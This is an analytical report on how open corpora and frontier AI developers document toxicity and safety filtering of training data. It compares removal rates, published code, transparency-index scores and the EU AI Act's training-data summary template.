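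The same report describes a filter for private information in academic PDFs in much more detail. A language model, Gemma 3 12B, read the first page of each document and looked for sensitive personal details. A smaller version read the first 5,000 characters and identified the type of document. The developers then applied rules based on whether people normally publish that type of document, so naming a person's employer was acceptable in a conference paper but not in a bank statement. The filter removed 4.9% of the PDFs. Developers could describe a toxicity filter in the same detail.

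### Corpora that filter by address

RefinedWeb, the corpus behind the Falcon models, set the pattern for much of this filtering. Its developers removed pages from unwanted sites using a long blocklist and a list of scored words to look for in web addresses. The RefinedWeb paper argued against using a model to judge page quality. Soldaini and colleagues accepted that argument when they chose Dolma's quality rules, though they used classifiers for toxicity. Only about 580 billion tokens of RefinedWeb are public, which makes it difficult to compare the corpus before and after filtering.

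FineWeb's developers also removed adult and malicious sites by URL. According to the dataset card, they deliberately avoided toxicity classifiers, which are known to over-flag text about particular social identities. The card also warns that a significant number of toxic documents remain. The developers had much the same worry that motivates the idea of a value-shaping filter, and concluded that the abusive text would do less damage than the classifier. They don't appear to have tested this by measuring both harms.

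Penedo and colleagues released FineWeb's code, the software library behind it and the small models they trained to compare processing steps, so an outsider can rerun the address filter on a Common Crawl snapshot and list the pages it removes. They also released FineWeb-Edu, a subset of 1.3 trillion tokens that a classifier selected for educational content. This selection kept under 9% of FineWeb's tokens. It removes far more text than any toxicity filter, and other developers have since treated it as a substitute for one.

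DCLM published a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl so that researchers could test different ways of choosing training data from it. Its own selection, DCLM-Baseline, starts with rules in the style of RefinedWeb. After deduplication, a fastText classifier picks the top 10% by quality, according to *OLMo-Detect*. The examples of good writing used to train Dolma 3's quality classifier include two sources that DCLM had chosen.

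DCLM-Baseline has no separate toxicity filter. Its most important filtering step is a quality classifier that keeps only the top-scoring 10% of documents. If people in some community rarely write in the style of a helpful explanation, their text could become much scarcer in the corpus even though no filter judged it offensive. The pool of documents is public, so a researcher could score a set of pages by or about a particular group and count how many reach the top 10%.

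### C4's word list, with and without

C4's filter is much simpler to document because it removes any page with even one match to a public word list, known as LDNOOBW. The rule and the list define the filter exactly, since it doesn't depend on a hidden classifier or a particular version of an outside service. But they don't show whose writing was removed, and later audits found that the losses fell disproportionately on minority groups.

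A developer who writes only "we trained on C4" hasn't said whether the word-list filter was applied. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a small German-first model for phones, describes the word list as an optional part of C4's pipeline, and Longpre and colleagues used a version without it. Because both versions exist, auditors can compare them to find the removed pages without running any code from the original pipeline.

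A dataset that includes text from another also inherits its filtering. Dolma includes about 198 billion tokens from C4, which Soldaini and colleagues put through their own web pipeline. The C4 pages had presumably already passed C4's word list, so they went through two kinds of toxicity filter, while the rest of Dolma's web text went through one. Someone studying Dolma's coverage of a sensitive topic would need to separate the two sources, since a single word might have excluded a page about breast cancer or gay history from the C4 part but not from the rest.

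Developers still use the word list but have changed how they apply it. *From Data to Device* uses the German and English lists to calculate the ratio of profane words in each text, and removes the text if the ratio exceeds a set limit. A long article that quotes one obscenity should therefore stay in the dataset. Naming the list no longer fully describes the filter, because the limit determines how much text is removed. The whole pipeline, in which the profanity filter was one of many steps, reduced 4.83 trillion words to 0.94 trillion.

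### RedPajama and the practice of publishing scores

Together Computer tried to reproduce the training data of Meta's first LLaMA model in the first version of RedPajama, which has about 1.2 trillion tokens. Soldaini and colleagues reviewed what LLaMA's developers had published about their data and found no account of toxicity filtering. The developers had tested the finished model for toxic output, but those tests don't show whether they had filtered its training data.

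RedPajama rebuilds LLaMA's training corpus from Meta's published description, so it can reproduce only the steps Meta disclosed. If Meta used a toxicity filter and didn't mention it, RedPajama lacks that filter and contains text that LLaMA never saw. RedPajama is therefore weak evidence about what LLaMA learned from toxic text, even though its own data is open. LLaMA's developers did draw 15% of their mixture from C4, which was filtered with a known word list, so a faithful copy of that portion has the same filtering.

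Version 2 of RedPajama, which has about 30 trillion tokens, all from Common Crawl, leaves most of the filtering to its users. Its documents come with more than 40 measurements, and users set their own thresholds for what to discard. Two of the measurements concern toxicity: the number of matches with the LDNOOBW word list, and whether the page's site appears in a public catalogue of unwanted domains.

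Publishing filter scores and keeping the scored documents makes many questions about a filter easy to answer. Suppose that, of a million documents, 70,000 contain one or two listed words and 30,000 contain three or more. C4's rule, which removes any document with a listed word, would remove 10% of them, and a rule that required three matches would remove 3%. Anyone with the scores can calculate both figures, break them down by website and read the 70,000 documents that only C4's rule would remove. Making the same comparison with an ordinary filtered corpus requires going back to the raw web pages.

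The published scores describe possible filters, but a model's behaviour depends on the one its developer used. Soldaini and colleagues point out that RedPajama's light curation leaves the burden of filtering to model developers. A developer who writes only that a model was trained on "a filtered version of RedPajama 2" has disclosed almost nothing about toxicity. Publishing the filtering rule as well may document the filter completely, even if the rule is only one line of code.

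The available scores also limit the practice. A count of listed words can't distinguish a slur from a discussion of it, and a site's category doesn't describe individual comments. A classifier's score would help with both problems but add the classifier's own errors. Publishing everything also means distributing abusive text with labels that make it easy to find, which a developer might reasonably refuse to do. Developers can't use this approach for material that is illegal to possess.

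Ai2's toolkit for building Dolma requires users to specify a filter's unit of text, its scoring method and what happens to text above the threshold. As a partial compromise, a developer could publish that specification with the corpus, even without the scores. Dolma's specification would have shown in a few words whether its filter removes sentences or documents.

### Common Corpus and Apertus

Common Corpus is a large collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, much of it from old books and newspapers. Toxicity filters built for web text work poorly on this material because scanning errors garble the words and the prejudices of the period are often expressed in polite language. Arnett and colleagues developed a classifier for this kind of text and published it along with the labelled passages. The classifiers described in *Apertus* were trained mainly on those labels.

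Apertus's developers trained separate toxicity classifiers for English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese. An existing multilingual model, XLM-RoBERTa, turns each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a small neural network for the document's language uses those numbers to produce a toxicity score. For Chinese, the developers added labelled comments about sexuality from another dataset. They balanced each training set so that half the examples were toxic, and set aside 10% of the examples for testing. They published the classifiers and the scripts that prepare the data.

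The dataset's developers chose the version of each classifier that was most accurate on the test examples, but their description of the filter doesn't include the accuracy scores. Those scores would be of limited use anyway, because half the test examples were toxic, a much larger share than among documents on the open web.

Since the filter removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language, it would be natural to assume that the English training data lost its most toxic 5%. A footnote shows that much of it didn't go through the filter. The developers exempted code and mathematics, and also two large sets of English web pages, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Edu. They reasoned that a classifier for educational content had already filtered those. The effect becomes clear from the schedule for the larger of the two Apertus models, which has 70 billion parameters:

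| Stage of pretraining | Main English web text | Toxicity filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 trillion tokens | FineWeb-Edu | Exempt |
| 5 to 12 trillion tokens | FineWeb-HQ and FineWeb-Edu | FineWeb-HQ only |
| 12 to 15 trillion tokens | DCLM-Edu | Exempt |

The main source of English web text was therefore exempt for 8 of the 15 trillion tokens. In the middle stages, FineWeb-HQ supplied about 78% of the available tokens from these two sources. The smaller Apertus model stayed on the first mixture until 7 trillion tokens, so the exemption covered 10 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens. The exemption may be sensible, since educational pages probably contain little abuse, but a well-written page of racial pseudoscience might score highly on both educational value and toxicity.

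The record is also slightly unclear about other languages. The developers describe toxicity classifiers for nine languages, but elsewhere write that they did no toxicity filtering beyond the 20 languages with the most data, which could suggest that the filter covered all 20. Either way, more than 1,700 of the corpus's 1,811 languages had no such filter. Text in those languages avoided the risk of wrongful deletion by a poor classifier, but it also kept any abuse it contained.

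FineWeb-HQ contains the third of FineWeb that another quality classifier scored highest. Some of the most toxic 5% of pages would have failed this quality test anyway, so the toxicity filter only made a difference by removing pages that passed the quality test. The developers don't report how many pages that was, but the number would be more informative about the finished model than the 5% figure.

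Outsiders can locate the 5% cut because FineWeb, its multilingual counterpart FineWeb-2 and the classifiers are all public. A researcher would only need to score a large random sample of documents in one language to find the cut, and could then score any page of interest to see which side it falls on. Apertus's developers have also published the summary of training data that EU law requires, but this kind of check depends on the technical report and the classifiers.

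### The records side by side

"No toxicity filter" is a fair description of both FineWeb and Dolma 3. FineWeb's developers decided against a filter and gave their reasons, while Dolma 3's developers list every processing step for web pages and include no toxicity classifier. The data behind the first LLaMA model is listed as "filter not documented" because a filter may or may not have existed. In the table, "not stated" means that the developers describe a filter but leave out that detail.

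| Corpus and filter | Threshold | Removal rate | Code published | Removed text recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dolma:** "hate" classifier | 0.4 per sentence | 7.3% of characters; the datasheet has 1.01% of "data" for toxic sentences | Yes, with the classifier | Mostly, by comparison with the original pages |
| **Dolma:** "NSFW" classifier | 0.4 per sentence | 5.5% of characters; same conflict with the datasheet | Yes, with the classifier | Mostly, in the same way |
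| **Dolma:** list of excluded Reddit forums | On a list of banned forums, or over 10% of posts tagged NSFW | Not stated | Yes, with the list | Only from unofficial copies of Reddit data |
| **Dolma 3:** address filter; no toxicity filter | Banned word in the address | 0.9% of documents | Yes | Yes, by rerunning the filter on Common Crawl |
| **FineWeb:** address filter; no toxicity filter | Listed site or banned word in the address | Not stated | Yes | Yes, by rerunning the filter on Common Crawl |
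| **DCLM-Baseline:** quality classifier; no toxicity filter | Top 10% kept | About 90% of the documents that reach it | Yes | Yes, from the public pool |
| **C4:** word list | One listed word anywhere on the page | Not stated | Yes, with the list | Yes, from the version without the filter |
| **RedPajama 1:** no toxicity filter of its own; C4's word list on one part | As for C4 | Not stated | Yes | As for C4 |
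| **RedPajama 2:** scores only; no toxicity filter | Left to the user | None | Yes | Nothing to recover |
| **Apertus:** classifiers for nine languages | Top-scoring 5% in each language | 5% of documents, outside the exempt datasets | Yes, with the classifiers | Yes, by rescoring FineWeb and FineWeb-2 |

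## What frontier developers say in model reports and system cards

Outsiders can fill many of the gaps in the records of Dolma and Apertus by running the published code. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, generally publish neither their training data nor their filters, so outsiders have little beyond the companies' own descriptions. These usually appear in a system card or model card, a document published with a new model. The cards deal mostly with the model's abilities, tests and safeguards, and often include only a sentence or two about filtering.

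Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which hosts the transparency index, publishes a report on each company that includes the company's wording and a score for each indicator, with the reason for it. The December 2025 reports cover OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4, Google's Gemini 2.5, Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from a Chinese company. They are not evidence about newer models, which have their own documents.

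### Does the sentence describe a content filter?

According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the Claude 4 system card mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods during the training process, including deduplication and classification". This description doesn't make clear whether Anthropic removed any text for being toxic. Deduplication is not a content filter. "Classification" might mean a toxicity classifier, but developers also use classifiers to recognise languages, pick out well-written pages and sort pages by topic, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3. It is also unclear whether the filtering applied to the pretraining corpus, the smaller post-training datasets or both.

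OpenAI is more specific and names one of its filtering tools. In the o3 system card, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the company first describes "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks", without specifying what it filters out. It then says it uses "a combination of our Moderation API and safety classifiers" to help keep out harmful or sensitive content. OpenAI offers the Moderation API to other developers for flagging harmful text, so outsiders can at least look up its categories and try it on examples.

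OpenAI doesn't say which version of the filtering tool it used or the score at which it removed text, and it doesn't describe the "safety classifiers". The only content it names is explicit material, such as sexual content involving minors. Removing such material is a legal necessity and raises few questions about a model's values. OpenAI doesn't say in the card whether it also removed insults, slurs or extremist politics, which a reader interested in how filtering shapes a model's values would want to know.

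Meta did not describe Llama 4's filtering. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, which Meta prepared itself, lists "Not disclosed" for all three questions about data processing. Meta may still have filtered the data. Its general web page about training data includes a question about why the company processed or modified data, and the answer begins by saying that Meta "at times reformats data and/or applies labels". Reformatting generally doesn't count as processing under the rules of Stanford's transparency index, and labeling data does not by itself remove any of it.

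### Which kinds of text does it cover?

Google writes of Gemini 2.5, "We apply safety filtering to our pre-training data for our strictest policies." Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* reproduces the company's answer, which also lists six kinds of content that Gemini's safety policies cover: child sexual abuse, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit content, and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus.

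These policies restrict what Gemini may write, and Google filtered the pretraining data only for the "strictest" of them, which it doesn't identify. The list therefore doesn't show what Google removed from the data, and which policies it applied could make a large difference. A filter against child sexual abuse material should remove very little ordinary writing. A filter against hate speech might also remove posts in which people discuss the slurs used against them, and one against unorthodox medical advice could remove patient forums and much of the writing on the history of medicine.

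Google also lists "conditional pre-training" among its safety measures. The term usually means labeling training text, for example as toxic or non-toxic, so that the model learns to distinguish the two. If Google used the method that way, it deliberately kept some toxic text in the corpus, and a removal rate would only partly describe how it handled such text.

DeepSeek names more kinds of content than the others. The company writes that it uses filters to remove "raw data containing hate speech, pornography, violence, spam, or potential infringement", according to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. "Violence" is the broadest term here, since it appears in war reporting, crime novels and much historical writing. DeepSeek presumably didn't remove all of that, but the wording doesn't show what it kept.

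DeepSeek then describes a second step, which combines algorithms with manual review to reduce the effect of statistical biases on "the model's values". Of the five developers, only DeepSeek directly connects the contents of its training data with a model's values. It doesn't say which biases it looked for, what the reviewers took as unbiased, or whether it removed more text, added some or changed the proportions of different sources. Outsiders therefore can't tell in which direction DeepSeek tried to influence R1's values.

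### The descriptions beside the minimal filter record

The table compares these statements with the fields of the minimal filter record. Its last row gives each model's points on the index's indicators for processing methods, purpose and techniques.

| | OpenAI o3 | Anthropic Claude 4 | Google Gemini 2.5 | Meta Llama 4 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | General: reduce risks | Withheld as proprietary | General: safety and quality | Not disclosed | General: quality, safety, diversity |
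| Content named | Explicit material, including sexual content involving minors | None | "Strictest policies", not identified | None | Hate speech, pornography, violence |
| Tool and version | Moderation API, no version; other classifiers unnamed | "Classification" | None | None | "Filters" |
| Label source, threshold, order | None | None | None | None | None |
| Removal rate, errors, removed text | None | None | None | None | None |
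| Index points | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 (purpose) | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 (methods, purpose) |

None of the five gives any numbers, so there are no removal rates to compare. For Dolma there were three, and it was hard to decide which to believe.

The points are a poor guide to how much each company disclosed about content filtering. The point for methods requires a complete list, and Anthropic missed it partly because the word "including" left the scorers unsure whether its list was complete. Google named deduplication, safety filtering and quality filtering, but introduced them with "such as" and also missed the point. DeepSeek earned it with an answer that doesn't mention deduplication, a step that nearly every developer of a web corpus takes. OpenAI scored nothing for techniques, though it was the only one of the five to name a tool.

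Wan and colleagues had two people score each answer independently, and the two agreed on 89.4% of the answers before discussing the rest. But a one-point difference between two companies may be due to phrasing, so the quoted answer is more useful than the score to anyone who wants to know about a particular filter.

### What the transparency index found

The missing numbers are less surprising given how little developers disclose in general. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index (Wan et al.) scored 13 companies, and the average was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32 and Meta 31.

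Training data was among the most opaque areas. On average, companies earned 15% of the points for describing the properties of their data, such as its size and languages, and 31% of the points for explaining how they acquired it. IBM earned every point in the part of the index that covers data, computing power and other inputs, including all three for data processing. Mistral and Midjourney earned no points in that part.

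The 17-point fall overstates how much companies' behaviour changed. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new in 2025 and only nine were unchanged, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. The set of companies also changed. Still, of the nine companies scored in both years, seven did worse, and some of the losses aren't due to the new rules. For instance, AI21 Labs reported in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, but gave no figure in 2025.

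Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. For six companies, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, the researchers had to gather the information themselves. A low score for one of these six could partly reflect information the researchers missed, although all the companies had a chance to correct their scores.

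Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also describes a decline in transparency in 2025, but it appears to be based on the same scores, so it shouldn't count as a second measurement. Islam and Zaman were still using the December 2025 edition in October 2026.

### Does disclosure carry over to the next model?

Islam and Zaman took 24 of the index's indicators, all related to pretraining, and applied them to 41 model entries from 17 families. Of these, 27 were open-weight and 14 were fully open. The results for data processing were:

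| Indicator | Open-weight entries that met it | Fully open entries that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Processing methods | 10 of 27 | 14 of 14 |
| Processing purpose | 14 of 27 | 14 of 14 |
| Processing techniques | 6 of 27 | 14 of 14 |

Developers of open-weight models more often explained why they processed their data than how. Google's answers about Gemini likewise earned a point for purpose and none for the rest. Stating a purpose is easy because it commits the developer to very little, whereas describing the technique might let someone find a mistake.

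The difference between the two groups is partly a result of the method. Islam and Zaman classed a model as fully open if its developer gave substantial access to training code and to the data or information needed to reproduce it. They also accepted published data-processing code as evidence when scoring. A developer who had released such code was therefore likely both to be classed as fully open and to get the point for techniques. The 14 out of 14 result describes these models, but it doesn't show that openness by itself makes a company write better documentation.

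Across 24 comparisons between one release and the next within the same model family, the total score fell in 11 cases, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. On the processing indicators, developers gained nine points and lost 13.

The processing score for Meta's Llama models fell from 3 for Llama 1 to 0 for Llama 2, then returned to 3 for Llama 3.1. Over the same period, Meta became less specific about its sources. It listed seven sources with their shares for Llama 1, including 67% from Common Crawl, but gave only broad categories for Llama 3.1, such as 50% general knowledge and 17% code. Even someone who knew every processing step for Llama 3.1 couldn't rerun the filters without knowing which data to run them on.

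The audit ends at Llama 3.1 because Islam and Zaman generally included a model only if its developer had published a technical report, and Meta published none for Llama 4. Wan and colleagues gave Llama 4 no points for processing, so extending the sequence to include it probably gives 3, 0, 3, 0, although different people assigned the last score. The technical-report requirement may also have excluded other models with little documentation, which would make the 27 open-weight entries look better than open-weight models in general.

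A developer can get a perfect score on the indicators without stating whether it filtered for toxicity. Llama 1 scored three out of three, yet Soldaini and colleagues found no account of toxicity filtering in Meta's documentation. Both findings can be correct, because if Meta applied no toxicity filter of its own, it could describe every processing step without mentioning one. Developers earn points for a complete list of steps, and a reader can infer that there was no toxicity filter only by trusting that the list is complete.

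DeepSeek's scores have declined steadily, from 6 out of 24 for its first three entries to 3 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, released in 2026. All 41 entries met the requirement to describe the stages of training, so at most two of V4-Flash's three points can be for data processing. Probably none of them are, since the other requirements that open-weight developers met most often were those on training objectives and data size. If so, DeepSeek has published less about how it processed V4-Flash's pretraining data than CRFM credited it with publishing for R1.

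Islam and Zaman gave credit for an older description only if the developer had stated that it still applied, so a company's score could fall even if it withdrew nothing. DeepSeek's filters may not have changed, and if so, one sentence saying this in the new report would have kept the points. Without that sentence, readers can only guess whether V4's data went through R1's filters.

The audit also doesn't cover closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. If a developer documented several sizes of a model together, one well-described size could earn the point for all of them. A language model did the first round of scoring, and both researchers then checked every decision. The second researcher saw the first one's conclusions, so the paper can't report how often two independent readers would have agreed.

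### Filtering studies with published numbers

Developers and academics do publish figures when filtering is the subject of a research paper. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on data with and without text that could help someone make biological weapons. They report that a filter removed 8.42% of pretraining documents. None of the five frontier developers gives a removal rate with its unit for any filter. Compared with the unfiltered models, the filtered models knew less about the subject and were harder to teach the missing knowledge afterwards.

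This is close to a direct test of whether filtering training data shapes a model's values, but the researchers measured knowledge of biology rather than how a model treats people. The same design would work for toxicity.

In 2025, Anthropic published a study called *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. The researchers used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data, then trained models on the rest. On a test of this knowledge, the filtering reduced the models' margin over random guessing by about a third, with little effect on useful abilities.

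Neither this study nor the Claude 4 system card shows that the card's word "classification" refers to this filter. Developers try many methods in research that they never use in a product. Anthropic may have used this filter, a stricter or looser one, or none for a released model. Even if it used this one, a filter against weapons information wouldn't show how the company treats insults or hate speech. The study does show that Anthropic can build such a filter and measure its effects, and that it was willing to publish results on a far more dangerous subject than toxicity.

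### How much do the reasons for secrecy cover?

Companies have given several reasons for not publishing more. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic told CRFM that its purposes and techniques were proprietary and that it was protecting "competitive advantages and intellectual property". For training data, Google mainly cites security risks, including privacy attacks and data poisoning. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits give companies a motive to reveal as little as possible about their data. Anthropic settled one such lawsuit for $1.5 billion. A detailed enough record of what a company filtered out could also help people find that material.

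These reasons apply much more to some fields of a filter record than to others. The ratings below are rough judgements. "Misuse" covers both planting harmful text and looking for what the filter removed.

| Field | Competition | Lawsuits | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Tool and version | Strong | Weak | Moderate |
| Label source | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
| Threshold and reason | Moderate | Weak | Moderate |
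| Order in the pipeline | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
| Removal rate, overall | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Removal rate, by source | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Measured errors | Weak | Moderate | Weak |
| Removed text | Moderate | Strong | Depends on the content |

The competition argument is strongest for the classifier itself. A company may have paid for thousands of expert labels, and a rival with the finished classifier would benefit from them without paying. A threshold alone would help less, since the rival could find a suitable one for its own classifier by training a few small models, as Longpre and colleagues did. A rival would learn almost nothing from the overall removal rate, but a breakdown by source would reveal which sources the company used and how much it took from each.

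IBM's case shows that a company can disclose these details about its training data and still sell models, but it doesn't show that a company leading the field could do the same. IBM puts the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, and it sells mainly to other businesses, which have their own reasons to ask about training data. A company that spends far more on a model and competes for the top position has more to lose from disclosure.

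The risk of lawsuits is a serious reason to withhold the removed text. A company has to copy a document before it can filter it out, so a list of removed web pages is also a list of pages the company copied, including some it never trained on. A copyright holder could use that list in court. Publishing error rates carries a different legal risk. If a company reports that its filter misses 20% of abusive text, and its model later produces abusive text aimed at someone, the figure could help show that the company knew about the problem. Neither risk applies to reporting that a filter removed 5% of tokens, because that figure doesn't identify any document or show how often the filter fails.

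How much secrecy the danger of misuse justifies depends on what the filter removes. Publishing the documents that a weapons filter removed would give someone planning an attack a convenient set of sources, and nobody should publish child sexual abuse material in any form. But insults and slurs are easy to find online, so a sample from a toxicity filter would give people who want them very little, though it could still expose the private individuals whom the posts attack. A company that uses the same secrecy policy for all its filters is applying an argument about weapons to material where it barely applies.

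A company could also name the categories its filter targets and state the share of tokens it removes, while keeping the classifier private. Some companies already disclose their security measures in this partial way. Companies once worried that describing how they protect their models from theft would help thieves, but Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13, including Anthropic and Google, now disclose their protective measures in enough detail to earn the point. They judge that this level of disclosure weakens security little, if at all.

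DeepSeek already names categories, but none of the five developers publishes an overall removal rate, and their stated reasons don't explain why. Another possible explanation is that few people with influence over them have asked for one. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want details about training data because they take on some of a model's risks when they build on it, whereas ordinary users have little use for such details. They also found that five large members of an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, all ranked in the middle of the index, and infer that these companies want to avoid the bottom but gain little from reaching the top. Publishing a removal rate wouldn't raise their scores, because the index awards no point for it.

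## What the law requires a training-data summary to say about filtering

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". These providers are organisations that put models capable of many different tasks on the EU market. The summary must follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

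Recital 107, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, sets the level of detail. The summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", and it should help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests to enforce their rights. The recital's examples are a list of the main datasets and a prose account of the other sources, with no mention of filtering. The omission makes sense for copyright holders, who mainly need to know what data went into a model, but anyone studying a filter needs to know what it excluded.

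The template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) has three sections, which cover general information, data sources and data processing.

### Deadlines, fines and exemptions

The duty began on August 2, 2025, and a new model's summary must be public by the time the model reaches the EU market. Providers of models already on the market before that date have until August 2, 2027. They may leave gaps in those summaries if the information is unavailable or too burdensome to retrieve, as long as they explain why. OpenAI's o3, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all came out before August 2025, so the later deadline applies to any of them on the EU market.

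According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, providers of open-source models can be exempt from two other documentation duties, but not from publishing a training-data summary.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the duty to publish a summary since August 2, 2026. *Article 101* of the EU AI Act allows it to fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office sent formal requests for information in late August 2026 to more than 30 companies that had published no summary.

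It is less clear who would challenge a summary that is published but misleading. The AI Office can check whether a provider filled in the template correctly, but under the Commission's notice it can't check whether specific content was in the training data. The notice cites the European Commission's *Recital 108* for this, but the recital rules out work-by-work assessment only "in terms of copyright compliance". Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the AI Office's public complaints tool excludes these duties, so a researcher who suspected that a summary concealed a filter couldn't use it. Companies that build products on the model have their own complaints channel, and a provider's staff can report anonymously.

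The Digital Omnibus, the EU's July 2026 package of amendments to the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but left the rules on summaries in place. The European Commission's annotated text shows no change to Article 53. The Commission had kept the option of reviewing the template before enforcement began, but it still offers only the version of July 24, 2025 for download.

### Which removals does section 3.2 cover?

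Section 3.2, "Removal of illegal content", is the only mandatory part of the template about content filtering. It has a single field, for a "general description of measures taken" to keep content that is illegal under EU law out of the training data. The Commission gives blacklists, keywords and model-based classifiers as examples. The main targets are child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised use of protected works. Providers don't have to disclose trade secrets or specific details of their internal practices.

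The Commission calls these measures "advisable" where the data is likely to include illegal content, so a provider that took no such measures could presumably write "none" and still complete the field.

The instructions also exclude "data selection practices, for example to increase the capability of the model". Three examples show where the boundary lies:

| What the provider removes | Does section 3.2 cover it? | Why |
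|---|---|---|
| Images of child sexual abuse | Yes | The images are illegal |
| Insults and slurs that break no law | No | The text is lawful, so removing it is a choice about data selection |
| Opinions that lean towards extremism without inciting violence or supporting terrorism | No | The same |

A provider that removed all three kinds of content could describe only how it detects abuse images. The two undisclosed filters could change which political opinions a model can explain well and how it responds to angry people.

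Toxicity filters are harder to classify. EU law requires member states to criminalise public incitement to violence or hatred against racial and religious groups, so a filter against such incitement belongs in section 3.2. But toxicity classifiers are trained on people's judgements, not legal rulings, and most rude comments are legal. It seems defensible for a provider using such a classifier either to describe it in section 3.2 as a measure against illegal hate speech or to treat the whole filter as data selection and not mention it.

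Even a filter aimed only at illegal content can remove mostly lawful text. Suppose that 0.01% of a billion documents are terrorist propaganda, and that a filter catches 90% of the propaganda but wrongly flags 0.5% of everything else. The filter removes 90,000 pieces of propaganda and about 5 million lawful documents, so 98% of what it removes is lawful. Much of that would probably be war reporting, history and political argument. The provider could accurately describe the filter as a measure against terrorist content, and the template has no field for error rates.

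The exclusion of data selection also covers quality classifiers such as DCLM-Baseline's, however much text they remove.

### What the fields on data sources reveal

The template comes closest to covering the filtering of lawful content in section 2.1, on public datasets. Providers must name each large public dataset and, if they used only part of it, "indicate the general approach to selecting those parts". Common Crawl snapshots count as public datasets, so a provider that filtered abusive pages out of one arguably has to mention it here, although "we selected pages for quality and safety" would probably be enough. The Commission may, however, have had other kinds of selection in mind, such as using only the German pages. The field also doesn't apply to pages that the provider's own crawler collected.

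Heavy filtering can mean that a provider no longer has to name a dataset in the summary. Providers must name large public datasets, which are those that make up more than 3% of the provider's public data of that type after filtering. Suppose a provider's public text datasets total 1 trillion tokens after filtering, and one of them is a forum archive that began with 40 billion. If a toxicity filter cuts the archive to 28 billion tokens, its share is 2.8%, and the provider can include it in a general description of the smaller datasets without naming it.

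For pages it crawled itself, a provider must list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content scraped, if it used some of that content for training. Smaller companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A domain missing from the list was not necessarily blocked, since the provider may never have crawled it or may have collected too little from it. The ranking is based on what the provider scraped, so a filter may later have removed most of a listed forum's posts. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* notes that the "size" used to rank domains could mean file size, tokens or something else.

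In the section on synthetic data, providers must give information about the AI models that generated their training text, but not about models they used only to clean data. A provider that trained its toxicity filter on a language model's labels, as Arnett and colleagues did, wouldn't have to name that model.

### Why the reported sizes don't give a removal rate

Section 1.3 covers the total amount of training data. For text, the provider ticks one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. This is the size after pre-processing, so readers can't calculate a removal rate from it without also knowing the size before.

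The size bands are so wide that also reporting the size before filtering would hardly help. FineWeb, for example, would fall in the top band both before and after deduplication. The middle band spans a factor of 10,000, so two providers that each started with 9 trillion tokens would tick the same box even if one removed 1% and the other removed 90%.

The Commission also lets one summary cover several models if their separate summaries would be identical. If a company trained two models on the same sources but ran a toxicity filter for only one, the two summaries might well be identical, and a single document could then cover both.

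### Where a provider could say more

Most parts of the template end with an optional comment box, and section 3.3 is an optional field for other information about data processing. The Commission encourages providers to use section 3.3 to describe measures that bear on rights under EU law, and its notice lists non-discrimination among those rights. A provider that had tested whether its filter removes too much writing by or about a minority could therefore report the result there. A provider could also include a complete filter record, or a link to one.

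Providers can use the comment box in section 2.1 to give the sizes of individual datasets, though this is optional. Readers can usually find the original size of a public dataset, so they could then calculate how much of it the provider left out. The result wouldn't show how much was removed by content filters rather than other steps, but it would give readers more information than any mandatory field does.

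### The documentation that regulators can request

Providers must write a much fuller account that the public doesn't see. Article 53(1)(a) requires technical documentation, which the AI Office and national authorities can request, and Annex XI to the Act lists what it must contain. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended list, which includes "curation methodologies (e.g. cleaning, filtering, etc.)", how the provider selected the data, and any methods for detecting unsuitable sources and identifiable biases.

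That wording isn't limited to illegal content. A provider that removed lawful insults should therefore describe the filter to the AI Office, even if its public summary doesn't mention it. Annex XI doesn't specifically require a threshold or a removal rate, though, so a regulator might have to ask for them. The Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments that providers can use to show they comply with the Act, includes a standard form for this documentation. Regulators must keep what they receive confidential.

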